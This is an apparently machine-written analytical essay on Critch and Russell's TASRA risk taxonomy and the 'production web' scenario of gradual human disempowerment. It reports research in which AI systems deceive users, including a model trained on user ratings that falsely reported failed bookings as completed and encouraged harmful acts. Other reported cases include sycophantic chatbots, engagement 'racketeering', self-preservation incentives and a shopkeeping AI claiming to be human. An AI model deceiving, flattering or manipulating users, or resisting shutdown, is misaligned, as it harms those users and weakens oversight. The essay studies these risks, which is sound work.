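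A week after Critch's story, Christiano posted his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective that developers train a system on matches what they intend. In the story, alignment is harder than Christiano expected and society handles AI more competently, but the outcome is still worse than he expected. When Critch asked him to name a misaligned machine in it and explain why it was misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. The plots are so similar that one reader thought Critch and Christiano differed only in how they used the word "aligned". But there is also a practical difference, because if the software is as untrustworthy as Christiano imagined, less competition and better institutions may only delay the disaster.

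### A million systems at 0.9999

Some of the disagreement was about words. Critch complained that Christiano used "aligned" as a yes-or-no term, which is dangerous if it means treating numbers close to 1 as though they were 1. One to the millionth power is 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the number is the probability that one operation goes well, each operation has that probability regardless of how the others went, and a single failure is fatal. Critch's 2020 calculation about a million risky operations depends on the same assumptions.

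A production web could easily break these conditions. If a million companies each have a 0.01% chance of going bad, about 100 will, and a society might well survive those if the rest helped contain them. If all the companies run on one model, they may go bad together, and the chance that none does is then closer to 0.9999 than to zero. Or 0.9999 might be the share of its owners' wishes that each company fulfills, in which case the average across a million companies is still 0.9999.

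Losses of that last kind multiply along a chain in which each system designs its successor and passes on 99.99% of what it had. About 99% would remain after 100 generations, and about 37% after 10,000. This version fits the production web best, since there software upgrades other software and boards gradually give up their checks. But it assumes that errors accumulate. Critch mentioned that systems above some level of alignment might instead help repair their remaining faults, so that later generations improved, but he doubted that many systems would start close enough for this to work.

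Christiano was happy to speak of degrees of alignment and thought it made no difference. On his reading, the systems in the story could do something much better for their owners, know this, and don't care, which puts them very low on any scale of alignment. Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to say "misaligned". That left the question of why people would keep using such systems. Critch answered that each part of the web serves the people who deal with it just well enough for them to let it continue, even though the web as a whole doesn't serve people well enough.

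### Whether anyone could agree to stop

Shulman objected that only a few actors would need to agree. In 2021 he put the US economy at more than $20 trillion, the US with its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries over matters far less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. AI advisers that don't lie to their users will warn governments that unrestrained automation would kill everyone, including their leaders. Shulman therefore expected leaders to act out of self-preservation, as they do to avoid nuclear war, and not as they do on climate change. He allowed for an exception if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the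 superpowers could stop them.

Critch asked Shulman for a percentage and offered his own. He gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments more willing to regulate. His estimate in May 2023 was far higher, which suggests that Shulman's argument didn't reassure him for long.

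The 2021 figure is compatible with much of what Shulman wrote. Shulman accepted that the US and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it hard to believe that competing corporate boards could do the same without an extreme failure of alignment, both in the companies and in the governments overseeing them.

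Another commenter described a flash war that starts without malice or recklessness. Military AI systems that are loyal but poor at bargaining recommend hair-trigger threats, sincerely assure their leaders that this is safe, and then carry out the threats when something goes wrong. Shulman doubted that systems powerful enough to control nuclear weapons would be so bad at forecasting the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might overrate a system's judgment in one field because it was excellent in others. That seems a fair point about war, where one mistake may be enough to cause disaster, but it is weaker for the production web, because the advisers would have years of worsening evidence to report.

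Another question in the comments was why the automated executives wouldn't propose a truce themselves. If each of them could see where the competition was heading, one could bring a plan to its board and then to the other companies. Critch had blamed the boards' failure to bargain partly on antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a more general reason: automating is profitable whatever other firms do, so a voluntary agreement among firms doesn't enforce itself. These are good reasons to expect boards to fail but weaker reasons to expect governments to fail, because a government can change its antitrust law and impose a tax, although other countries might not follow, a problem raised in version 1c.

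Kulveit and colleagues have a reply to Shulman that Critch didn't make. Governments look after citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines as police might become less responsive still. Redistribution wouldn't necessarily fix this, because citizens who depended on the state for their income would have less power over it. This is a strong argument about democracy, but Shulman's case rested on leaders' fear for their own lives, which the ruler of an oil state feels as much as any other leader.

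*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called an "A-corp", considers the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment as they accumulated wealth. It answers that much of the protection will have to be political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to survive, but with less effect, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise on, draft and carry out laws. An election that changes nothing is a real possibility, but politicians would have to hand over a great deal to AI systems first, and voters can punish them while they do it.

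The most detailed criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is sociological. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in both this paper and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says both accounts include only feedback that reinforces the danger and neglect feedback that would hold it back. People respond to what they think is happening, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Widespread fear of AI could therefore produce movements, bans or open conflict well before the technology itself made a response unavoidable. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

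This complaint about emphasis is fair, but it overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. The criticism applies more strongly to the first half of Critch's stories, where millions of people lose their jobs, though with generous severance pay, and almost nobody objects. It is less reassuring about the ending, because opposition could lead to regulation but could also split countries into hostile camps, and Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would make people safer.

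### What it would cost to keep people

Christiano thought that even if boards and governments failed to stop the competition, owners who cared about people would lose very little. A company that pays for human needs has less to reinvest than one that doesn't, so its share of the economy shrinks, but slowly. In his example, the average owner saves 99% and a more generous one saves 95%. He estimated that the generous owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

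Christiano didn't state a growth model, and the result depends on one. In the simplest model, everyone earns the same rate of return *r* and reinvests a fixed fraction *σ* of that income, so wealth grows as *e*^(*σrt*). Suppose the generous owner reinvests 95% and the rest of the economy reinvests 99%. When the rest of the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and the owner's share is 69% of what it was. For the share to halve, the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold. On this model, Christiano overstated the loss, so his argument is stronger than he presented it.

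The answer changes if saving is measured as a fraction of wealth instead of income. If the generous owner spends 5% of their wealth every year and everyone else spends 1%, the loss depends on how many years the growth takes. When the economy grows by 73% a year, it takes about 17 years and the owner's share falls by half. At 3% a year, it takes about 312 years and the owner keeps roughly three millionths of the original share. "About half" is therefore not a general result, though the 31% figure is the better comparison because economists usually measure saving as a fraction of income.

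The assumption that everyone earns the same return matters even more. The generous owner might also insist on human checks that lower the return.

| Generous owner's return, compared with everyone else's | Share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| The same | 69% |
| 10% lower | 28% |
| 25% lower | 8% |
| 50% lower | 0.8% |

Spending on people costs little compared with being slow. This fits Critch's reply, in which he agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run but argued that ignoring them would bring an early advantage. But the return is lower because the owner has to check software that they can't fully trust. With trustworthy software, the owner could drop the checks and stay near the top row. So the argument about cost leads back to the argument about the automated chief executive.

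Critch tried to describe an advantage that didn't depend on misaligned software. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture grows within A that cares only about power and efficiency. Its AI systems serve it faithfully, so the misaligned parties are the people. The subculture makes A more productive, B copies it to keep up, and eventually people who care only about power and efficiency run both cultures. Christiano asked why the subculture would win in the first place, since people with kinder aims can also invest for the future. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared goals find it easier to cooperate. Christiano answered that an American manufacturer that freely gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business, so competition wouldn't favor such cooperation. The exchange ended without agreement on this point, and Critch said he would try to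 turn the main confusions into a new post.

Both men were talking about people who own assets. Someone who lives on wages has no investments to compound, and if wages disappear, that person's share of the economy goes to zero even if the machines do what their owners want. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI companies could then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew quickly. Cheap entertainment wouldn't help, because it wouldn't create more farmland. Unless governments redistribute, this could plausibly lead to mass poverty without misalignment, but not yet to extinction, because the shareholders are people and would go on buying food.

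Economists have also begun asking whether an automated economy could keep growing without workers' money. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "automation breakaway" as the point at which saving from machines and "artificial labour" covers all the investment further automation needs. Artificial labour is AI that does employees' work but can be owned and multiplied by investors like equipment. Until breakaway, automation relies partly on the savings of the workers it displaces, so it could undermine its own funding.

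An example with invented numbers shows how breakaway can happen. An economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers, who save a tenth, and 40 go to owners, who save half. Automation needs 25 units of investment a year. The owners provide 20 and the workers 6, so the workers' savings are still needed. Later, output falls to 95, of which workers receive 25 and owners 70. The owners now save 35, which is enough on its own even if automation needs 30. Edhan and Hellman derive the general result that a shift of income toward owners can sustain automation even when the latest step reduces total output.

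Their model supports the claim that a production web could pay for itself. It doesn't show that such an economy would stop serving people, because the model includes owners who receive the income and presumably consume what they don't save. Labor income doesn't have to vanish either. If AI makes the remaining workers productive enough, their pay can hold steady or rise while the number of jobs falls.

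An economy with no human consumers is a more distant prospect. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the use of AI models, uses a two-stage scheme from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. In the first stage, labor's share of income falls sharply, but people remain the main consumers. In the second, artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human labor entirely) both produces and consumes, and governments must decide how much of its capital to take for people. The production web belongs in the second stage. The paper covers only the first, on the ground that the second occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

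### How far the 2023 text answers the critics

In the 2021 comments, Christiano asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake. *TASRA* doesn't mention those comments, but its new account of the companies' objective answers his question. Software that imitates executives can pick up goals that no shareholder chose. Shareholders already tolerate such goals in human executives and limit the damage through boards, audits and dismissals.

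The answer also concedes much of Kosoy's point. Software that has learned by imitation to pursue market share and status for itself is still misaligned with its owners in the ordinary sense. Critch and Russell even kept the older line about "objectives misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being". In the next sentence they still refer to the companies' "production objectives", although production is no longer the companies' goal.

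Software that served its owners well would at least give a worried board a straight answer. This weakens one possible defense of the wording, that the companies are misaligned with humanity but still aligned with their owners, as a cigarette company might be. Critch and Russell do say in the introduction that harm to society can arise from interactions among systems, or from the misuse of otherwise aligned systems.

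The last step of their summary leaves out shareholders, which matters here too because software that obeys its owners would protect people if the owners told it to. For the deaths to happen, the software must disobey its owners, the owners must not care, or the companies must have no owners. Kulveit and colleagues mention the last possibility when they note that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Version 1d is the closest of Critch's stories to this possibility, but the 2023 paper omits that version.

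Rohin Shah probably gave the fairest reading in a summary he drafted for his newsletter on alignment research. He thought that failures of alignment and of coordination each made the story much more plausible, and that it would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed, which makes his position more moderate than the stories suggest. Shah still guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, while Critch wanted more newcomers to work on cooperation.

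None of this affects the story's place in the 2023 taxonomy, which classifies a production web as Type 1 whether its companies are loyal or treacherous. Someone deciding whether to fund alignment research or treaty negotiations would need to know which kind of company to expect.

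## Language-model systems in the 2023 stories

Critch and Russell finished *TASRA* within seven months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they mostly treat language systems as mass-market products. Apart from the production web's management software, the paper describes four language systems, each in its own story: a generator of hate speech for a company's internal tests, an advice bot, an email helper and a mediator for governments. The first two stories are Type 2 (bigger than expected) and the other two are Type 3 (worse than expected).

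### A leak and a popular advice bot

In Story 2a, "Hate Speech Leak", a social media company wants software that flags hate speech. To test it, researchers train a text generator to write a large amount of artificial hate speech, and its inventive arguments help the company build a very good detector. The artificial hate speech then accidentally leaks onto the internet, where people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults." Containment fails, though only text escapes, not a running system. The story is Type 2 because the company meant to keep the generator's output to itself and so expected no major effect on society.

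In a footnote, Critch and Russell compare the leak with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. Because Microsoft deliberately released Tay to talk to the public, they suggest classifying it as Type 3 or perhaps Type 5 (criminal weaponization). They say the more recent problems with Microsoft's Bing Chat may be similar. Type 3 fits Tay better because the malice came from users, not from Microsoft.

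In Story 2b, "The Indulging Advice Bot", a chatbot helps people talk through their stresses. Users in a six-month trial report large benefits and almost no regrets, so a free version goes online, and soon more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The bot often suggests getting some distance from the source of stress. If only one person in a group of friends hears this, they may think about quitting a job and then forget it, but when several friends hear it, they find that they are all considering it, and whole groups leave their jobs or colleges together. Public education suffers and unemployment rises.

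The trial missed this because it didn't recruit groups of friends. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user has four close friends who decide independently whether to use the bot. If 5% of people use it, the chance that at least two of the four do is about 1.4%. If half of people use it, the chance is about 69%. The bot's advice can stay the same while its social effect goes from rare to normal. The story is Type 2 because the makers intended the release but didn't foresee how many people would use the bot or how they would use it together.

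Critch and Russell's remedy is "scope sensitivity", which means that a system should act differently, and usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies of it are running and where. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a relaxing walk, but if a million copies did the same, the park would be terribly crowded. Each copy would need a rough count of the others, so the copies would have to communicate a little, perhaps through human overseers.

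The advice bot couldn't do this, because people can download it and run it offline. The operator of an online service at least knows how many users it has. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that one default personality couldn't suit them all. But Story 2b depends on which users are friends, and an operator can't tell that from the number of users.

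### The email helper as a feedback loop

In Story 3a, "The Cynical Email Helper", a company with over a billion users offers software that drafts replies and privately explains each draft. When Julia invites the user to a party, the helper suggests arriving an hour late because of an earlier plan with Kevin. It adds that the user need not mention Kevin, since Julia might be jealous or offended. The helper learns from whether users send its drafts, and users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous. Over several years, people become secretive, easily offended and distrustful.

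The following numbers are invented. Suppose the helper has two styles of explanation, plain ("9:00 leaves you time to get there") and anxious ("don't mention Kevin"). Users send 50% of drafts that come with a plain explanation and 60% of those with an anxious one. Each week the company retrains the helper so that each style's share of explanations matches its share of the drafts users sent the week before. If *a* is this week's share of anxious explanations, next week's share is 0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*)). The ratio of anxious to plain explanations therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 every week. The table assumes the helper starts with 1% anxious explanations and each user sees 20 drafts a week.

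| Week | Anxious share | Drafts that users send | Anxious explanations per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.1% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6% | 50.6% | 1.2 |
| 25 | 49% | 54.9% | 9.8 |
| 40 | 94% | 59.4% | 18.7 |

The company tracks the share of drafts that users send, and by that measure the product appears to be steadily improving. Nobody measures how the explanations affect people. A much smaller difference in send rates would have the same effect more slowly. If users sent 51% of the anxious drafts instead of 60%, the anxious style would take about four and a half years to reach half of all explanations.

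The makers in the story wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. If they had, and had used the answers to take 15 points off the anxious style's score, that style would have scored 45 against the plain style's 50, and its ratio to the plain style would have shrunk by a tenth each week. A penalty of less than 10 points would only have slowed its spread. A survey that wasn't used in training would have had no effect unless someone acted on it in another way.

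The damage also has a second stage, which a survey might catch too late. As frank messages become rare, people take offense at them more easily, so the helper's warnings start to come true, as the arrest predictions do in Story 1a. The story is Type 3 because one company made the helper, expected it to affect a great many people, and didn't expect it to hurt them.

### A mediator that governments can't give up

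Story 3b, "The Corrupt Mediator", moves the same mistake from individuals to institutions. A new company sells language tools for negotiations that involve too much communication for staff to handle, and governments begin to use them for laws and treaties. The software learns to increase engagement, which the company treats as a sign of good performance. It keeps settling small disputes, which relieves the officials involved, while the agreements between their governments become increasingly complex. Eventually the governments depend on it for foreign affairs. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

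The officials who use the mediator are better off from day to day, so their satisfaction is little evidence of whether their countries benefit. Many governments choose to rely on the mediator, but the story isn't Type 1 (diffusion of responsibility), because one company created the software. It is Type 3, assuming, as seems natural, that a company selling to large institutions expected a large effect. If a start-up had created the software with only small customers in mind, the story would be Type 2.

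Later in the paper, Critch and Russell propose AI mediators as a possible way to reduce war. In an exercise they suggest for researchers, Alice knows the goal of a video game, Bob has the controller, and an assistant called Medi offers Alice messages to send him. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus a penalty for each message Alice has to write herself. Medi gets credit only if its message helps. This is a much better measure than the one for the email helper, which gets credit whenever a user sends its draft, but it relies on the game's score, and friendships and trade relationships have no equivalent.

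### Three ways to fail a user

Critch and Russell list three problems that can arise when one system learns from one user:

- **Deception:** a system may earn good feedback partly by misleading the user about how helpful it is.
- **Racketeering:** a system that learns to increase engagement may create new problems for the user, who then relies on it more. It might weaken the user, for example, or raise other people's expectations of them.
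- **Self-preservation:** such a system has an incentive to keep the user from turning it off, and either deception or racketeering could achieve this.

The mediator is a clear case of racketeering, and the email helper is a partial one, since people who find every message risky will want more help. Neither system has to plan anything. In the worked example, the update rule doesn't mention anxiety, and the anxious style spreads only because users send more of the anxious drafts. No story is specifically about self-preservation, though the governments in Story 3b would find the mediator hard to switch off even if it did nothing to stop them.

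One partial remedy is an assistance game, a game between a user and an AI system. The system's objective is to serve the user's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from the user's behavior. Deceiving the user is then a poor strategy, because it makes that behavior less reliable evidence of what the user prefers. An email helper designed this way would treat a sent draft as evidence of what the user wanted, not as the goal, so it would gain nothing by frightening users into sending drafts.

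Critch and Russell note that a system can still malfunction if its designers set up the assistance game wrongly. If the helper assumed that people only ever send messages that are good for them, it would treat every nervous click as approval. They also note that the simplest assistance games ignore the possibility that the technology changes what people want. Someone the helper has made anxious may sincerely prefer anxious advice, and the helper would then provide it. They add that protecting a whole society is much more complex than serving one person.

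### What the four stories leave out

All four systems produce text, and people act on it by pressing send, quitting their jobs or signing the treaty. None uses software tools to carry out a long task on its own. Story 1b's management software does direct staff by itself, but it depends on a future algorithm, and Critch and Russell don't connect it with the chatbots of 2023.

The four stories also include no system that hides goals from its developers, so a developer who relied on the stories would have little reason to look for one.

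The stories also leave out imitation of human writing, except for Story 1b, where the companies' software copies business leaders. A language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human text before any user rates it, and can pick up flattery or spite from that text. Bing Chat may be an example, since it sent some early users declarations of love or threats that no sensible feedback scheme would have rewarded. Feedback also affects a model's behavior, and *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) attributes sycophancy, a chatbot's excessive agreement with its user, at least partly to human ratings that favor agreeable answers.

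### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a real model would go in behaving like the email helper. They repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. When a booking tool failed, admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had gone through safety training.

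The harm could also be selective. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. Story 3a's proposed survey could miss this kind of harm. If those 2% felt five points worse on a ten-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only a tenth of a point.

Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but made the model look better on standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. Their result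 about the 2% makes this weakness less serious, because the harm requires only that a few real people reward bad advice.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a similar loop at Meta with real users. They trained a chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users had given to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version that weighted this reward most heavily received 28% more Love reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the model learned to use "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, sometimes in the middle of a conversation.

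That is nearly the opposite of racketeering, since the model was ending conversations it should have continued. The direction of the failure depends on which signal the company rewards, and rewarding long conversations might produce a chatbot that keeps users from leaving. People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) already complained of chatbots that end every exchange with more questions.

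Developers can also look for these failures before release. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward schemes for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. In simulated conversations, rewarding longer messages from users made the users more distressed. Rewarding agreement made them appear less distressed, but they also wrote less, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that they were disclosing less. Asking about feelings could mislead the email company in the same way.

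Zhu and colleagues then trained a version of Ash on a mixture of 26 signals and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users, while a similar number used the old version. The share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more positive feelings and more insight. The result suggests that a company can avoid the email helper's mistake if it measures more than use. But Zhu and colleagues still wanted to increase return visits, among other aims, and the trial didn't measure symptoms of depression.

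None of these experiments caused harm on the scale of a society, so the tree doesn't strictly apply to them yet. If a company released a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, honestly believing that high ratings meant satisfied users, any widespread harm would be Type 3. Widespread harm from Meta's chatbot would also be Type 3 if its makers had not seen the test results. Slingshot knows which of its reward schemes distressed simulated users, so harm from releasing one of them would be Type 4, willful indifference.

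### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

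OpenAI's own tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It began the release on a Thursday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and started to restore the old version on Monday, whereas the email company in Story 3a took years to notice its problem.

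The update best fits Type 3, if the harm was widespread enough to count, because ChatGPT as a whole had a major effect on society and OpenAI didn't expect the update to be dangerous. Judged as a technology in its own right, the update would be Type 2, because OpenAI says it expected a "fairly subtle update". The testers' unease isn't enough for Type 4, because they had noticed an odd tone rather than a substantial risk to society. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for some time, and after the rollback it knew what such a reward could do. If it repeated the launch without a test for sycophancy, Type 4 would fit better.

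### What AI advice does to people

Story 2b assumes that people act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. About 60% of a comparison group who had talked about hobbies said the same, which suggests that some people report following almost any suggestion. The advice was rarely harmful, but it produced no lasting gain in well-being over the chat about hobbies.

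Story 3a assumes that people reward a system that is bad for their relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In a live experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those given a more critical one. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

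The closest test of the email helper's slow effect is a three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, among other conditions. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives at the end (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one, mainly because they felt it understood them.

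These results support the general mechanism of Story 3a better than its details. Users did prefer a system that made their relationships somewhat worse, but it did so by reassuring them, whereas the story's email helper makes its users nervous. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people didn't place more blame on the other person in a conflict after a single sycophantic conversation. The evidence so far shows mild disappointment with other people, but not the distrust in the story.

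Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the main evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and let some of them consult a chatbot first. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet it moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. Participants also found an even more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with the 54.6% who chose flattery, because people may want some flattery but no more than current chatbots provide.

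This result is good news for Story 3a, since it suggests that ordinary chatbots inform people more than they mislead them. It is less reassuring for Story 2b, where the danger is that everyone moves in the same direction. Advice that makes people's decisions more alike helps if the advice is good, and it did make answers more accurate in the objective tasks, but bad advice would spread mistakes in the same way.

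Repeated use may matter more than tailoring the advice to each person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice and found that time spent with the chatbot changed how close and useful it seemed more than personalization did. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, in which emotional support changed people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. Some purpose-built products seem to help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students reported better well-being after using the Flourish app.

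The main trials of personal advice assigned chatbots to individuals, not whole groups of friends, so like Story 2b's fictional trial, they could miss effects that appear only when friends all use the chatbot. If a mass-market chatbot caused a wave of resignations today, the case would be Type 3 rather than Type 2, because no large AI company could plausibly say that it had expected no major effect on society.

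### When the harm stops being a surprise

The tree classifies risks partly by what the creators expected, but doesn't specify when they must have expected it. At launch, the email company doesn't expect its helper to cause harm. If an employee showed in the second year that the helper was making people anxious, and the company kept training it on sent drafts, the same product would move from Type 3 to Type 4. Critch and Russell expect this to be common, because employees who notice a risk may find it hard to change a strategy that is already profitable.

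In Story 4, "Harmful A/B Testing", a company called X-corp automatically tests variations of its product and learns to gain users by getting them to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Employees object, and one of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors can't make sense of the system and find no fault, so X-corp carries on. The racketeering is much the same as in Story 3b, except that people inside the company have seen it.

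Published research can serve the same role as those employees. A company that trained a chatbot purely on users' approval in 2023 might honestly have been surprised by the result, but Cheng and colleagues have since warned that such training favors sycophancy. The evidence is mixed, though, and a developer who had read Conlon and Schwardmann could reasonably expect an ordinary chatbot to do little harm to most decisions. That developer would still belong under Type 3 if the expectation turned out to be wrong.

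Better tests also give companies a reason not to run them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes ways to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, in public policy, finance and health. A company that runs such tests and releases a model despite bad results is willfully indifferent, while one that never tests can still say it was surprised. A regulator using the tree to assign penalties would therefore have to consider what a careful company would have checked, as well as what this company knew.

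## How far language-model agents match the story's early steps

Language models now do some of the work that Critch and Russell imagined an algorithm doing, so readers can check parts of the production-web story against events. The story can be divided into six steps, and the early ones are much further along than the late ones.

| Step in the story | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software combines language with planning | It exists and is widely available |
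| Machines do engineering, including work on AI software itself | AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, but people still guide most changes |
| Machines manage firms | Small trials, mostly unprofitable, usually with people in support |
| Automated firms prefer to trade with one another | A hint from a simulation, but no clear real case |
| Mines, power companies, builders and factories supply one another without people | No case |
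| The firms survive attempts to stop them | No meaningful test yet |

*TASRA* describes a single published algorithm, but real companies used general-purpose language models and connected them to web browsers, email, payment accounts and other tools. Such a model can now come up with a product, build a website for it and buy advertising. The trials of automated management show that it is worse at following its own plans for months.

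### Engineers before managers

In Critch and Russell's story, managers automate their own jobs first, and an "engineer-assistant" comes later. In reality, automation began with software engineering. In July 2026, the start-up Skyfall AI announced that it was working on an automated chief executive, and Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026) presented the project as the next novelty after coding agents.

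That is the order of version 1b from 2021, which the 2023 paper left out. If the order doesn't matter, as Critch claims, then either order would do little to support the story.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, provides the best figures on automated engineering. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If the 91% and the 88% describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of those changes were largely AI's work and still needed this human help.

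Those numbers come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The report also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and noted that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved.

AI can write most of the code for a new model without speeding up its development much, because coding is only one part of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes 100 days to develop, with 30 spent on coding and 70 on choosing experiments, running them and checking the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the total falls to 73 days, and faster coding alone could never bring it below 70.

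Six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports, citing a podcast from ten days before the interview, that AI agents already control part of the computing power set aside for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments.

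In the invented example, those agents do the work that takes up the other 70 days. If they halved that time while coding stayed ten times faster, development would take 38 days instead of 73. So the share of experiments that agents run matters more for the story than the share of code they write. Google has not published the share of experiments that agents run, or how much of the recent improvement came from automated research.

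The October finding and the November remark can both be true. Each new model may be harder to build than the last, and AI may do the extra work. AI would then be a major factor in progress even if progress were no faster than before. Google may also have learned something from the three models it released after Argon. But both statements came from people with reasons to favor one conclusion. The October finding appears in a chapter on losing control of AI, where rapid acceleration would be bad news. Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company whose parent, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and fast progress helps to justify that spending. The October finding is the better evidence because it directly addresses the speed of the whole process. The number of releases is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same progress among more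 models.

Kavukcuoglu also acknowledged that the laboratory is still far from a full cycle in which AI develops one generation after another without people, and said that Google doesn't intend to give up human supervision entirely. In the story, by contrast, the engineering software upgrades the management software, with no mention of a person approving the upgrade. Automated engineering is now advanced enough to make this step believable, but it still involves human engineers.

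### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

The longest published trial of automated management is a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, described in the company's *Project Vend* (2025). The shop began with a small fridge. A version of Anthropic's Claude model, which the staff called Claudius, ran it. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, sold metal cubes at a substantial loss after employees goaded it, and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

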